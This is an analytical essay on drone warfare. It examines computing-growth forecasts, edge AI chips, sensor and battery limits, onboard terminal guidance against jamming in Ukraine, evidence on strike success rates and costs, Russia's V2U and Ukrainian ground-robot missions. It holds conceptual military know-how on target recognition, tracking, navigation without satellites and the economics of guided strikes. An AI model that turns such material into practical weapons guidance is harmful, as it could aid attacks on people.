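The American defence analyst P. W. Singer, presenting his book *Wired for War* (2009) at the Carnegie Council in New York, said that microchips double their computing power every two years. He concluded that within 25 years military robots would be "a billion times more powerful in their computing", and said he meant this literally, as the power of an iPhone multiplied by a billion.

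The conclusion doesn't follow. A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, so reaching it in 25 years requires a doubling every ten months.

| Doubling time | Growth over 25 years |
|---|---|
| 10 months | about 1,000,000,000 times |
| 18 months | about 100,000 times |
| 2 years | about 5,800 times |
| 2.5 years | about 1,000 times |

With a two-year doubling time, a billionfold increase would take 60 years. Singer also made the claim to the Air Force Association, according to Jordan's *Predators?*, and it appears in print in Brookings' *A Defense Force of Terminators Is Almost Here*, which predicts the billionfold increase by 2030 with a doubling "just under every two years". In Brookings' *Rise of the Machines*, Singer uses a doubling time of 18 months, but that would still produce an increase nearly 10,000 times smaller than he claims.

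A billion would be possible if the doublings kept coming faster. Ray Kurzweil has argued for something like this, and Ilachinski's *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy* (2017) summarises his view as the claim that the time between successive advances shrinks exponentially. But Singer relied on Moore's law, the observation that chips improve at a roughly steady exponential rate, and ordinary processors have since improved more slowly. According to CNAS's *China’s Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies* (2018), computing power doubled about every 20 months for several decades, then every two to two and a half years.

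Singer's point that the drones of 2009 were the Model T Fords of robotics doesn't depend on a billionfold increase in computing. Even a thousandfold increase would be enormous. But anyone who plans for a billionfold increase and gets only a few thousandfold has overestimated the available computing by a factor of several hundred thousand.

### Computing per dollar and per watt

The best current data cover the chips in AI data centres. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, updated in November 2026, tracks what buyers get for their money. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, using specifications for 102 of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) measures how much energy such chips use for each calculation.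 In the table, "16-bit" refers to the length of the numbers a chip works with. Shorter numbers make arithmetic faster but less precise, and neural networks usually still work well with the lower precision.

| What improves | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| 16-bit computing per dollar, Nvidia GPUs | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
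| 16-bit computing per watt, best Nvidia GPU each year | 2007–2025 | 55% | 1.6 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| 16-bit computing per unit of energy, data-centre GPUs | 2016–2024 | 45% | 1.9 years | *To Store or To Regenerate?* |
| Memory bandwidth per watt, best Nvidia GPU each year | 2007–2025 | 19% | 3.9 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar, Nvidia GPUs | 2007–2025 | 8% | 9.2 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |

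Computing per dollar and per watt has therefore been growing exponentially, doubling about every two years. Older estimates are similar or somewhat slower. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives doubling times of 2.1 years for computing per dollar and 3.0 years for computing per watt, while Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives two years for computing per watt.

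None of these figures is precise enough for a 25-year forecast. Epoch AI's series covers only 12 quarters, and the 90 per cent confidence interval for its doubling time runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years. Over 25 years, that range implies an increase of anywhere from about 1,900-fold to about 240,000-fold. Progress was also uneven. Epoch AI found that computing per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A comparison over a longer period gives a similar average rate, though. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as powerful, so it provides 37 times as much computing per dollar, which is again a doubling roughly every 1.7 years.

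Both Epoch and Del Sozzo's team use the maximum speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets. Real programs often run more slowly because the processor has to wait for data from memory. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which that data arrives, has improved much less than processor speed.

Some of the past gains are also hard to repeat. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits built for the matrix multiplications that neural networks rely on. Together with hardware support for 16-bit numbers, they raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. This may be why energy efficiency improved elevenfold from 2016 to 2020 but only threefold from 2020 to 2024. A trillion 16-bit operations took 14.14 joules on a 2016 chip, 1.28 on a 2020 chip and 0.44 on a 2024 chip. The doubling time for efficiency rose from about 14 months to about two and a half years. Three chips are weak evidence for a lasting slowdown,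 but a single average rate for 2016 to 2024 would hide the change between the two periods.

Manufacturers can also speed up chips by having them calculate with even shorter numbers. Halving the length usually doubles the speed, but manufacturers can do this only a few times, going from 16 bits to eight, then four, and so on. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that popular estimates of GPU progress are nearly twice as high as their own because those estimates compare chips working with numbers of different lengths.

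The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, according to Epoch, which is fast enough to produce Singer's billionfold increase. But this total grows largely because companies buy more chips, and a small drone doesn't have room for an ever-growing number of them.

### Better algorithms

Software can improve without any change in the hardware. Researchers measure this by tracking how much the computing or money needed to reach a fixed test score falls each year. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* estimates that improvements in language models were equivalent to doubling computing power every 5 to 14 months. That is faster than the hardware trends, but the estimate is very uncertain. Over five years, the gain could be anywhere from 20-fold to 4,000-fold.

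*The Price of Progress* (2025) measures how fast the price of reaching a given score falls, excluding the part of the fall due to cheaper hardware. It estimates that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much each year. If the price of reaching some score fell tenfold in a year, the improvement from algorithms would therefore be about sevenfold. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, a model costing $0.10 did about as well as a $1.00 model had done three months earlier.

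These figures are for language models, whereas a drone mostly needs software that finds and follows objects in images. Image recognition has also improved a great deal, but there is no good reason to assume that it improves at the same rate, especially on blurred, jolting footage of camouflaged vehicles. A great advantage of better software is that it adds no weight to a weapon. An army can load it onto drones it has already built, provided their processors can run it.

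### What fits in a small drone

The power consumption of Nvidia's best chip rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. Data centre operators can add power lines and cooling, but a small drone's computer shares a battery with the propellers, and both the battery and any cooling add weight. The drone's designer therefore cares about how much computing a few watts can provide.

Many chips already serve this market. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) puts embedded processors for cameras, small drones and robots in a separate class, well below the chips for self-driving cars. These processors mostly use 8-bit numbers. *Lightweight Transformer Architectures for Edge Devices in Real-Time Applications* (2026) lists the Hailo-8, an Israeli chip that performs 26 trillion operations a second on 2.5 watts, and Google's Coral, which performs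 4 trillion on 2 watts. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots, reaches 275 trillion but can draw 60 watts. *Performance Analysis of Edge and In-Sensor AI Processors* (2026) surveys processors that run on less than a fifth of a watt, and describes a Sony image sensor with built-in computing, so that far less data has to leave the sensor.

Running a powerful computer at reduced power works less well than using a chip designed for low power. *Pagoda* (2025) reports a test of the Jetson AGX Orin running BERT, a language model, on batches of 32 inputs. At full power the computer drew 62.2 watts and took 1.9 seconds per batch. With its processors slowed down and some of them off, it drew 15.6 watts and took 16.7 seconds. The job took 8.7 times as long and used more than twice as much energy, about 260 joules instead of 119. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres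 every second, so such a delay would matter. A vision program might slow down more or less than BERT did.

The evidence that small chips improve as fast as data-centre chips is much weaker. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the AI processor in Apple's phones has stayed at about 35 trillion operations a second since 2023, because Apple has concentrated on memory bandwidth and on how well its parts work together. Qualcomm, by contrast, advertised a 45 per cent gain over its previous phone processor. Manufacturers measure these speeds under different conditions, so a doubling time calculated from them would be unreliable. Small chips benefit from many of the same manufacturing advances as large ones, so there is reason to expect steady progress, but the two-year doubling was measured on data-centre chips.

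### How phones made sensors cheap

A weapon that guides itself also needs to sense its surroundings. A modern phone contains several of the necessary parts: cameras, accelerometers and gyroscopes that detect movement, and a chip that works out the phone's position from satellite signals. Phone manufacturers buy these parts in enormous numbers, which spreads the high cost of designing a chip and preparing a factory to make it over many copies, each of which costs little to produce.

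Suppose a sensor costs $100 million to develop and $1 to make. An army that orders 10,000 for its missiles pays about $10,000 each. If phone companies buy 100 million, the price can fall to about $2, and a drone builder can buy the same part. Competition between phone makers also pushed suppliers to make smaller sensors that use less power, which is what drones need.

The Pentagon had paid for most of the technology behind earlier generations of American weapons, including the Global Positioning System, but Ilachinski found that by 2017 the technologies the Pentagon most wanted for autonomous weapons came almost entirely from commercial companies. He warned that terrorist groups could already combine shop-bought drones with free image-recognition software. In 2009, Singer had estimated that someone could build a drone much like the US Army's hand-launched Raven at home for about $1,000.

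Progress in sensors is harder to measure with a single doubling time than progress in processors, because a camera's quality depends on its resolution, sensitivity in dim light, speed and lens, and these don't improve together. Twice as many pixels may not help a drone recognise a tank if each pixel collects less light. Cameras have become cheaper and take better pictures, but that does not show that sensors follow Moore's law.

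Each kind of sensor also has physical limits that cheap manufacturing does not remove. An accelerometer measures acceleration, so a navigation program has to add up its readings to estimate the drone's position, and small errors accumulate. A constant error *b* in the reading makes the estimated position wrong by ½*bt*² after time *t*. If the error is a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the estimate is off by about 18 metres after a minute and nearly 1.8 kilometres after ten. Cheap motion sensors are good at keeping a drone level but, because of this accumulated error, poor at guiding it over a long distance without help. A satellite navigation chip avoids the accumulation, but its signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, and an enemy can jam them.

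Thermal imagers, which detect the heat of engines and bodies, have gained less from phones because few phones contain one. Firefighters, hunters and building inspectors also buy them, but in far smaller numbers than people buy phones. Thermal imagers need lenses of germanium or other special materials because ordinary glass blocks the radiation they detect. That radiation has a wavelength around 20 times longer than visible light, so shrinking the pixels stops improving the picture at a much larger pixel size than in an ordinary camera.

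### What does not double every two years

A drone's flight time depends on how much energy its battery stores for its weight, which is limited by the battery's chemistry. Battery makers cannot double that energy by shrinking the same materials, the way chipmakers could double the number of transistors on a chip. Phones and electric cars have made lithium batteries much cheaper, but a lower price does not make a drone fly longer.

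Carrying more batteries helps less than one might expect. The least power that a drone needs to hover is

P = W^(3/2) / √(2ρA)

where W is its weight, ρ is the density of the air and A is the area its rotors sweep. Doubling the weight with the same rotors therefore takes 2.8 times the power. On this formula, hovering time is longest when the battery weighs twice as much as the rest of the drone, and any further battery shortens the flight. A heavier explosive charge shortens it too, so range and payload compete for the same limited lift. Better motors can't change this much, because good electric motors already turn most of the energy they receive into motion. Even a perfect one would not double the flight time.

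Explosives have also improved slowly. Armies still use RDX, which they widely adopted in the Second World War. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of the charge, so doubling that distance takes eight times as much explosive.

Radio spectrum is limited in a different way. Nobody can manufacture more of it, and drones, soldiers' radios and jammers on both sides all compete for the usable parts. Claude Shannon's 1948 formula gives the most data that a link can carry:

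C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the number of bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band, S is the strength of the signal and N is the noise, which includes jamming. Because of the logarithm, doubling the transmitter's power when the signal is already strong adds only about one bit per second for each hertz of bandwidth. In open air the signal also weakens with the square of the distance, so doubling the range takes four times the power. Faster processors help by compressing video and switching frequencies, but they can't take a link beyond Shannon's limit.

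### Where faster chips help a weapon

Cheaper computing and sensors make a weapon better at finding, recognising and following a target, navigating when jamming blocks satellite signals, and hitting what it aims at. They do much less to improve its range, speed, payload or ability to see through fog.

Some gains in electronics nevertheless make up for slow progress elsewhere. By the cube-root rule, a weapon that lands half as far from its target can do the same blast damage with an eighth of the explosive. A lighter charge allows a smaller drone or a longer flight. A drone that recognises objects on board can use far less spectrum by sending its operator a short message instead of continuous video.

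Cheaper electronics can lower a weapon's price only by the amount the electronics cost. If a $500 drone contains $100 worth of electronics, making them free would reduce its price to $400. Cheap electronics have a larger effect on which weapons can have guidance. An army will not put a $50,000 guidance system on a $500 drone, but it may well put a $100 system on thousands of them.

More computing also doesn't bring a proportional increase in capability. A drone that already hits nine times out of ten can gain at most one more hit in ten, however fast its processor becomes. Epoch AI reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The best score on its capabilities index has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. A point on that index isn't a fixed amount of usefulness, so the linear rise doesn't mean that progress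 is slow. But a doubling of computing doesn't imply a doubling of what a machine can do.

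## How do a camera and a small computer let a drone reach its target unaided?

An FPV pilot most needs the video in the last few seconds of an attack, when the radio link is also most likely to fail. With a cheap camera and processor aboard, the drone can use software to fly the rest of the way after the pilot picks a target while the link still works.

### Why the link fails close to the target

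Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment. According to CSIS, these drown out control signals within roughly 200 to 300 metres, while larger jammers disrupt much wider areas. A drone may therefore fly several kilometres under good control, then lose contact with its pilot when its target is already in view. At 100 kilometres an hour, it still has about nine seconds to fly, which is far too long to go unguided and still hit a vehicle a few metres wide. Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too.

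The shape of the ground can also cut the link. The radio signals that control these drones travel in nearly straight lines, so the greatest distance between an antenna and a drone over perfectly flat ground is roughly

d ≈ 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the drone in metres. With a 10-metre antenna, a drone 30 kilometres away drops out of contact once it descends below about 17 metres. Real ground is worse. A 15-metre row of trees just in front of the target hides a low drone at almost any range. A second drone can relay the signal from higher up, but crews don't always have one.

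Even a working link can be too slow. CSIS mentions delays of two to three seconds, presumably on a poor or relayed connection, since nobody could fly an FPV drone by hand for long with that much delay. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 metres in two seconds.

Jamming has become much more common during the war in Ukraine. Jammers shrank during 2023 from multi-ton trucks to devices weighing 1 to 30 kilograms, according to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations. An interviewee in the study said that Russian jamming cut the accuracy of Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, from 70 per cent to 6 per cent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

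*Chasing True AI Autonomy* (Goncharuk, 2025) argues that where data links and satellite signals are unreliable, the only option is to put enough intelligence on board. However, both armies use at least one other option, and Goncharuk has an interest in the conclusion because he runs a company that develops autonomous systems.

### Cable or software?

A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries the pilot's commands one way and the video the other, so a radio jammer can't interrupt them, and the drone sends out no radio signal for the enemy to detect. It can fly along a trench or inside a building without losing the picture. Ukraine tried the idea from 2022 but struggled to produce such drones in quantity, according to Kostiuk and colleagues, whereas Russia expanded production from November 2024. Kostiuk and colleagues put the usual range of the Russian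 drones at 10 to 25 kilometres, with some reports of 50 or 65. The Institute for the Study of War noted that by September 2025 Russian forces had begun fitting cables to the Molniya-2, a cheap strike drone.

The cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to control. It also doesn't ease the shortage of pilots, because someone has to fly each drone all the way to the target. Goncharuk cites a member of a Ukrainian drone unit who said training a pilot to a basic level takes at least three months.

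A guidance module can be smaller than a bar of soap, and it takes over the part of the flight that demands the most skill, so soldiers can learn to use one in a day or less. But a pilot who controls a drone through a fibre-optic cable can see the target until impact and turn away if a civilian steps out from behind it, which a pilot can't do once a drone with onboard guidance has lost its link. An army with plenty of pilots and targets within 20 kilometres might reasonably prefer the cable.

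### From picture to impact

Onboard guidance starts with the camera, which may send the computer 30 or more pictures a second. Each picture is a grid of numbers recording brightness and colour, and a distant target fills very little of it. If the picture is 1,280 pixels wide and covers an angle of 60 degrees, a six-metre truck seen from the side is about 22 pixels long at 300 metres, seven at one kilometre and three at two kilometres. To recognise the truck from further away, the drone needs a narrower view, more pixels or software that works with less detail.

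A small neural network then looks for possible targets. Its first layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers respond to combinations of them, such as a row of wheels under a flat roof. The network learned these combinations from pictures that people had labelled. It draws boxes on the image, each with a label such as "truck" and a score for how well the contents fit that label. Lowering the minimum score for accepting a box catches more real vehicles but also produces more false alarms.

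Ukrainian developers mostly train small networks on small, specialised sets of pictures. These networks run on inexpensive chips and can be retrained quickly when the enemy changes its paint or netting. Avengers, a Ministry of Defence team that analyses drone footage, found that using several networks, each for a particular kind of footage, was much more accurate than using one network for all of it. The team tests its networks on a separate set of pictures that includes the same tank in different colours, in bushes and under an anti-drone net.

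Next, a person confirms the target. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, demonstrated this step to CSIS. The pilot found a moving truck in a magnified part of the picture and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took control of the drone.

Many drones do not use a neural network. Kostiuk and colleagues distinguish simple systems, which follow a patch of the picture that contrasts with its surroundings, from newer ones trained to recognise types of object. With a simple system, the pilot must identify the target, because the computer cannot distinguish a tank from a shed.

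Tracking means finding the same object in each new picture. If the camera takes 30 pictures a second, a truck doing 60 kilometres an hour moves only about 56 centimetres between them, so the software needs to search only a small area around the truck's last position. It also has to keep updating its record of the truck's appearance, because the truck turns and looks larger as the drone approaches.

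The last job is steering. If an object stays in the same direction while the distance to it shrinks, you are on a collision course with it. Sailors use this rule to avoid collisions, and guidance software can use it to hit a target by turning the drone whenever the target's direction starts to change. Steering is easiest when the drone chases its target from behind. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 45 seconds to catch a truck that is 500 metres ahead and driving away at 60. If the truck is coming towards it, they meet in 11 seconds, which leaves less time for corrections. A truck crossing from one side is even harder to hit, because the drone has to keep adjusting its aim.

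The makers of one such system, ZIR, claim that it can hit within about 90 centimetres of its aim point. CSIS's interviewees spoke only of a "reasonable radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thin. With VGI-9, another widely used system, the pilot can still adjust the drone's course towards a weak spot while the link lasts.

### Navigating by sight

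A drone also has to get near its target, and satellite navigation may fail long before it gets there. The simplest remedy is to keep flying straight. VGI-9 has a mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed area, so the pilot can take over again on the other side.

A drone can also track its movement by watching the ground with a camera. In visual odometry, software follows recognisable points, such as field corners, from one picture to the next and uses their shift to calculate how the drone has moved. Small errors still accumulate, though usually more slowly than with motion sensors. Comparing the camera's view with stored satellite pictures removes the accumulated error, because each successful match gives the drone's position afresh.

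Both methods need distinctive features in the camera's view. Drones made by Skydio, an American company, could at first navigate visually only below 30 metres, because too few features stood out from higher up. Better software raised the limit to 300 metres. Navigating over open sea is harder, and critics of autonomy have argued that such drones would therefore be little use over the Pacific.

Ukraine's long-range drones must cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border, and some follow routes with more than 1,000 waypoints. An industry representative told CSIS that some of the more advanced ones navigate by matching camera images to stored maps. But the Lyutyi, which has reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, still relied mainly on a human pilot for its final approach in early 2025. On small FPV drones, by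 contrast, a person usually flies most of the route and software completes it.

### Where the human leaves

In an ordinary attack with terminal guidance, the pilot chooses the target and then hands control to the drone for the final approach. The pilot is still choosing the target when software suggests some, as long as the drone can't attack one until the pilot accepts it. The drone is therefore semi-autonomous, even if it flies the last kilometre in radio silence.

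The classification is less clear when the drone loses its target and finds it again. If jamming interrupts the attack and the software then picks up the same truck, it is still carrying out the pilot's choice, but if it picks up a different truck, it has in effect selected a target. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian news article from September 2026, describes a drone that does more on its own. An operator guides it to an area, and after contact is lost it searches for the target and identifies it by itself. That drone is an autonomous weapon in the directive's sense if nobody has marked a particular target beforehand.

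The percentage of a process that is automated is a poor guide to human control. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian interceptor destroyed a Russian Shahed attack drone with 95 per cent of the process automated, according to Ukraine's defence minister. The same percentage could apply whether the operator's one click approved the target, which is the decision that matters most to lawyers, or only launched the interceptor.

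### How much does guidance improve the odds?

The figures usually cited for the benefits come from CSIS, which found in 2025 that the distance at which software could recognise a target had risen from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. It also found that the share of strikes that succeeded had risen from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Few Ukrainian drones could have benefited at the time, since the 10,000 with AI features that the military began buying in 2024 were a tiny fraction of that year's production.

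The success rates come from interviews. CSIS says that people from several military organisations and companies agreed on them, but it gives no count of attacks and no comparison of similar crews attacking similar targets. Some interviewees sell the technology, and people who work together may all be repeating the same estimate. CSIS also concludes that guidance makes success three to four times as likely, but the midpoints of its own ranges, 15 and 75 per cent, give a fivefold increase.

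To succeed, a drone must get close enough to lock on to a target and then hit it. Terminal guidance mainly improves the second step. Reaching the higher figure of 75 per cent therefore requires at least three in four drones to get close enough, even if the software never misses. If the same share of unguided drones get that close but only 15 per cent of all those launched succeed, then at most one in five of those that arrive hits the target. That hit rate is believable for average pilots attacking tanks surrounded by jammers, but less likely for good pilots, who according to CSIS already succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time.

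Independent confirmation is scarce. Kostiuk and colleagues say that even modest aiming software raised hit rates against moving vehicles and dug-in positions, but they give no figures. Their discussion of AI draws partly on CSIS and the maker of VGI-9.

The best newer evidence is a September 2026 trial described in the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Brave1 is the government's defence technology cluster. Seven companies each had up to three attempts at a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. Their drones had to fly two kilometres, lock on from at least 500 metres away and hit the vehicle with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies hit it at least twice.

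The trial is better evidence than estimates from interviews, because every company faced the same task. The result is consistent with a hit rate of 75 per cent but doesn't establish it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least two hits in three is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. At 75 per cent that chance is 84 per cent, so about six companies in seven should pass. But at 60 per cent, six or more would still pass nearly a quarter of the time. The ministry mentions no jamming, decoys or bad weather, and no unguided drones for comparison, so the trial doesn't show how much the guidance added or how it would perform at the front.

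The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold between January and September. Without a starting number, this is weak evidence of reliability, since using ten times as many guided drones would have the same effect. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones and that the forces use over 70 kinds of AI and machine-vision systems to hit targets.

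### What a hit costs

If each drone hits its target with probability *p*, a hit takes 1/*p* drones on average, which is 6.7 drones at 15 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent. CSIS's interviewees reported similar figures, with one or two guided drones achieving as much as eight or nine unguided ones.

Suppose a drone costs *C* and guidance adds *G*. A hit costs *C*/*p*₀ without guidance and (*C* + *G*)/*p*₁ with it, so guidance saves money as long as

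G/C < p₁/p₀ − 1

With success rates of 15 and 75 per cent, the right-hand side is 4, so guidance saves money as long as it costs less than four times as much as the drone. The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module costs around $50 to $100. The table uses the higher price with a $500 drone and also shows the results if guidance improves the success rate by less.

| Success without guidance | Success with guidance | Drones per hit | Guidance pays until it costs | Cost per hit |
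|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 75% | 6.7 → 1.3 | 4 times the drone | $3,333 → $800 |
| 15% | 30% | 6.7 → 3.3 | the same as the drone | $3,333 → $2,000 |
| 40% (skilled pilot) | 75% | 2.5 → 1.3 | 0.9 times the drone | $1,250 → $800 |
| 50% (best pilots) | 60% | 2.0 → 1.7 | 0.2 times the drone | $1,000 → $1,000 |

The case for cheap guidance is therefore strong even if CSIS's interviewees exaggerated a great deal. Doubling a poor success rate would justify a module as expensive as the drone. The module would save the army no money only if it slightly improved an already good rate, and even then the army would need fewer flights per hit, which matters when each flight occupies a whole crew.

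This calculation treats every hit as equally useful, but a drone that hits a tank's thick front armour may do less damage than one that a good pilot steers into the engine. If guided hits disabled the target only half as often as piloted ones, guidance would have to double the hit rate for the same number of drones to disable as many targets. The calculation also leaves out the work of fitting a module. Adapting ZIR to a new type of drone can take between several weeks and a month.

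Success rates also vary widely between targets, which an average doesn't show. Radio-controlled drones without onboard guidance may almost never succeed against a tank with a good jammer, and sending more of them won't help much, so guidance is very useful there. It might add very little for a competent pilot attacking an unprotected truck in the open.

### Russia's V2U

Russia's V2U is the drone most often cited as having gone beyond terminal guidance. Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of the drone's components in June 2025. It said Russian forces were using the V2U around Sumy, in north-eastern Ukraine, and that its AI could search for and select targets by itself. The agency also thought the drone might navigate by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground.

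If that is right, the V2U can count as an autonomous weapon under the directive, as the Harpy does. But its task is harder than the Harpy's, because a drone that chooses targets by camera has to tell a military truck from a farmer's.

It is unclear how often the V2U makes that choice, since wreckage rarely shows how the crew set it up. There is no public count of what these drones have hit, and CSIS's 2026 paper doesn't explain how the V2U picks its targets.

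An earlier Russian weapon, the Lancet loitering munition, is a reason for some caution. Zak Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told The Cipher Brief in 2024 that Russia had put AI chips in some Lancets, but that the autonomy didn't seem to be widespread or to work particularly well. In August 2025 a Russian defence industry source told the state news agency TASS that new AI technology let one operator control several FPV drones. According to the source, the operator switches from one drone to the next while the others cruise. This reduces the number of pilots needed but doesn't let the drones choose their targets.

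### How the software fails

Fog and heavy rain reduce contrast in the images the software relies on, and an ordinary camera captures little at night. A thermal camera helps in the dark, but fog and rain can make it ineffective too. Radar and sound are alternatives, but they also have limitations.

Camouflage hides the features that a network has learned to recognise, and decoys imitate them. Both armies use inflatable tanks and dummy guns. CSIS credits AI with spotting some decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but also lists them among the most pressing problems for automatic target recognition. Both can be true because camouflage and decoys keep changing. A network trained on last month's netting may detect targets under it but miss them under this month's, so developers keep retraining their models on new footage.

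A tracker can fail even after the pilot has chosen the right target. If a truck doing 60 kilometres an hour passes behind a barn for two seconds, it comes out 33 metres further on, and the software has to estimate where it will reappear. Smoke and dust cause the same problem. A tracker may also add a little of the background each time it updates its record of the target, until it is following a bush beside the road. If two similar trucks cross, it may follow the wrong one.

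Confusing similar objects becomes a bigger problem when a drone searches for targets on its own. Suppose an area contains 1,000 objects of roughly the right size, of which ten are tanks. A network that detects 90 per cent of the tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of the other objects for tanks will label nine real tanks and about ten other objects as tanks. A pilot who points the camera at a known tank avoids most of these errors, because the software has far fewer other objects to confuse it with. The same network can therefore work well for terminal guidance but be dangerous when it chooses its own targets.

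Correctly identifying a tank as a T-72 doesn't establish whether it is Russian or Ukrainian, since both countries use Soviet-designed tanks, or whether anyone is still inside. Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst, told UNN that the software compares camera pictures with stored examples but doesn't understand the situation as an operator does. Another expert warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could develop an error on the way and endanger Ukrainian troops or civilians.

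Designers also have to decide what a drone should do when it loses its target. It can continue towards the last known position, search for a similar target or abandon the attack. American policy would require a jammed autonomous weapon to abandon the attack if it could no longer stay within its commander's limits, because it couldn't receive new instructions. But a one-way drone that abandons its attack has usually wasted its explosive charge, which gives an army a strong incentive to let it search for another target.

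## Are machines replacing soldiers at the front, and does that save lives?

American forces invaded Iraq in 2003 without any ground robots. By 2009 they had about 12,000 in Iraq and Afghanistan, by Singer's count, and used them mostly for bomb disposal. A technician stayed well back and steered a small tracked machine with a camera and an arm up to a suspected bomb. The Pentagon reported in 2011 that disposal teams had found and defeated more than 11,000 improvised bombs with the help of robots.

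This is good evidence that robots save lives in at least one job, because someone in a padded suit would otherwise have had to walk up to many of those bombs. But it doesn't mean robots saved 11,000 people, because technicians usually survived disarming a bomb by hand, and a team without a robot could sometimes blow the bomb up from a distance or take another road.

In Ukraine, ground robots mostly haul supplies. Their effect on casualties is hard to judge because nearly all the figures come from Ukraine's government and army, which have reasons to make the robots look good. According to *Killer robots*, an April 2026 Deccan Herald article, Ukraine wants to convince Western partners that its outnumbered army can stay in the fight, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy hopes to sell Ukrainian systems abroad.

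### From 3,000 missions a month to 31,000

Ukrainian ground robots carried out just over 2,900 missions in November 2025, according to *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026). In October 2026 they carried out more than ten times as many, according to *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (Слово и дело, 2026), which gives the ministry's count of supply and evacuation missions for each month of 2026.

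| Month (2026) | Missions | Change on previous month |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | |
| February | 7,960 | +6% |
| March | 9,072 | +14% |
| April | 11,028 | +22% |
| May | 14,059 | +27% |
| June | 16,663 | +19% |
| July | 19,935 | +20% |
| August | 25,136 | +26% |
| September | 28,491 | +13% |
| October | 31,398 | +10% |

The year's total had passed 50,000 by early June and 170,000 by the end of October. Over these nine months the monthly count doubled about every four and a half months, though growth slowed in the autumn.

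The count probably reflects real missions, since units log them in Delta, the army's battlefield software, and the ministry says it verifies them there. But Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) explains that units earn points for each successful mission and spend them on equipment in an online marketplace. This encourages them to log every trip, and perhaps to split one delivery into two. The count also includes only successful missions, so it leaves out robots that never arrived.

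Most of the early growth in missions came from more units using robots, not from each unit using them more. *Ukraine’s Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year* (2026), from the government-run outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that the number of units operating ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May. That works out to about 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May. Some of the additional units may already have had robots and only started reporting their missions during this period.

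Very few of these missions involve fighting. The ministry's announcement for March gives 9,000 as the total for combat and logistics together, and its later series counts 9,072 supply and evacuation missions for the same month. Deccan Herald reported that the army carried out more than 9,000 missions that month with robots carrying explosives, machine guns or other weapons, but this looks like a misreading. In September UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* put the number of assault missions so far in the "dozens". That figure may be too low, or may use a narrow definition of assault, because one specialised unit says it runs operations almost every day.

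### Robots in the attack

In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with robots and drones and no infantry. The attack is known mainly from Ukrainian accounts. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Conducts Attack with Solely UGVs and FPV Drones* relies on the Institute for the Study of War and on a spokesman for Ukraine's Khartia brigade, who confirmed the location but gave no date. The reports said the robots destroyed the Russian positions.

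A video shows a smaller attack in the Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025. Ukrainian operators drove several robots, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives, towards a Russian trench. They detonated one and held the others back to watch. Two Russian soldiers held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, and walked to the Ukrainian lines.

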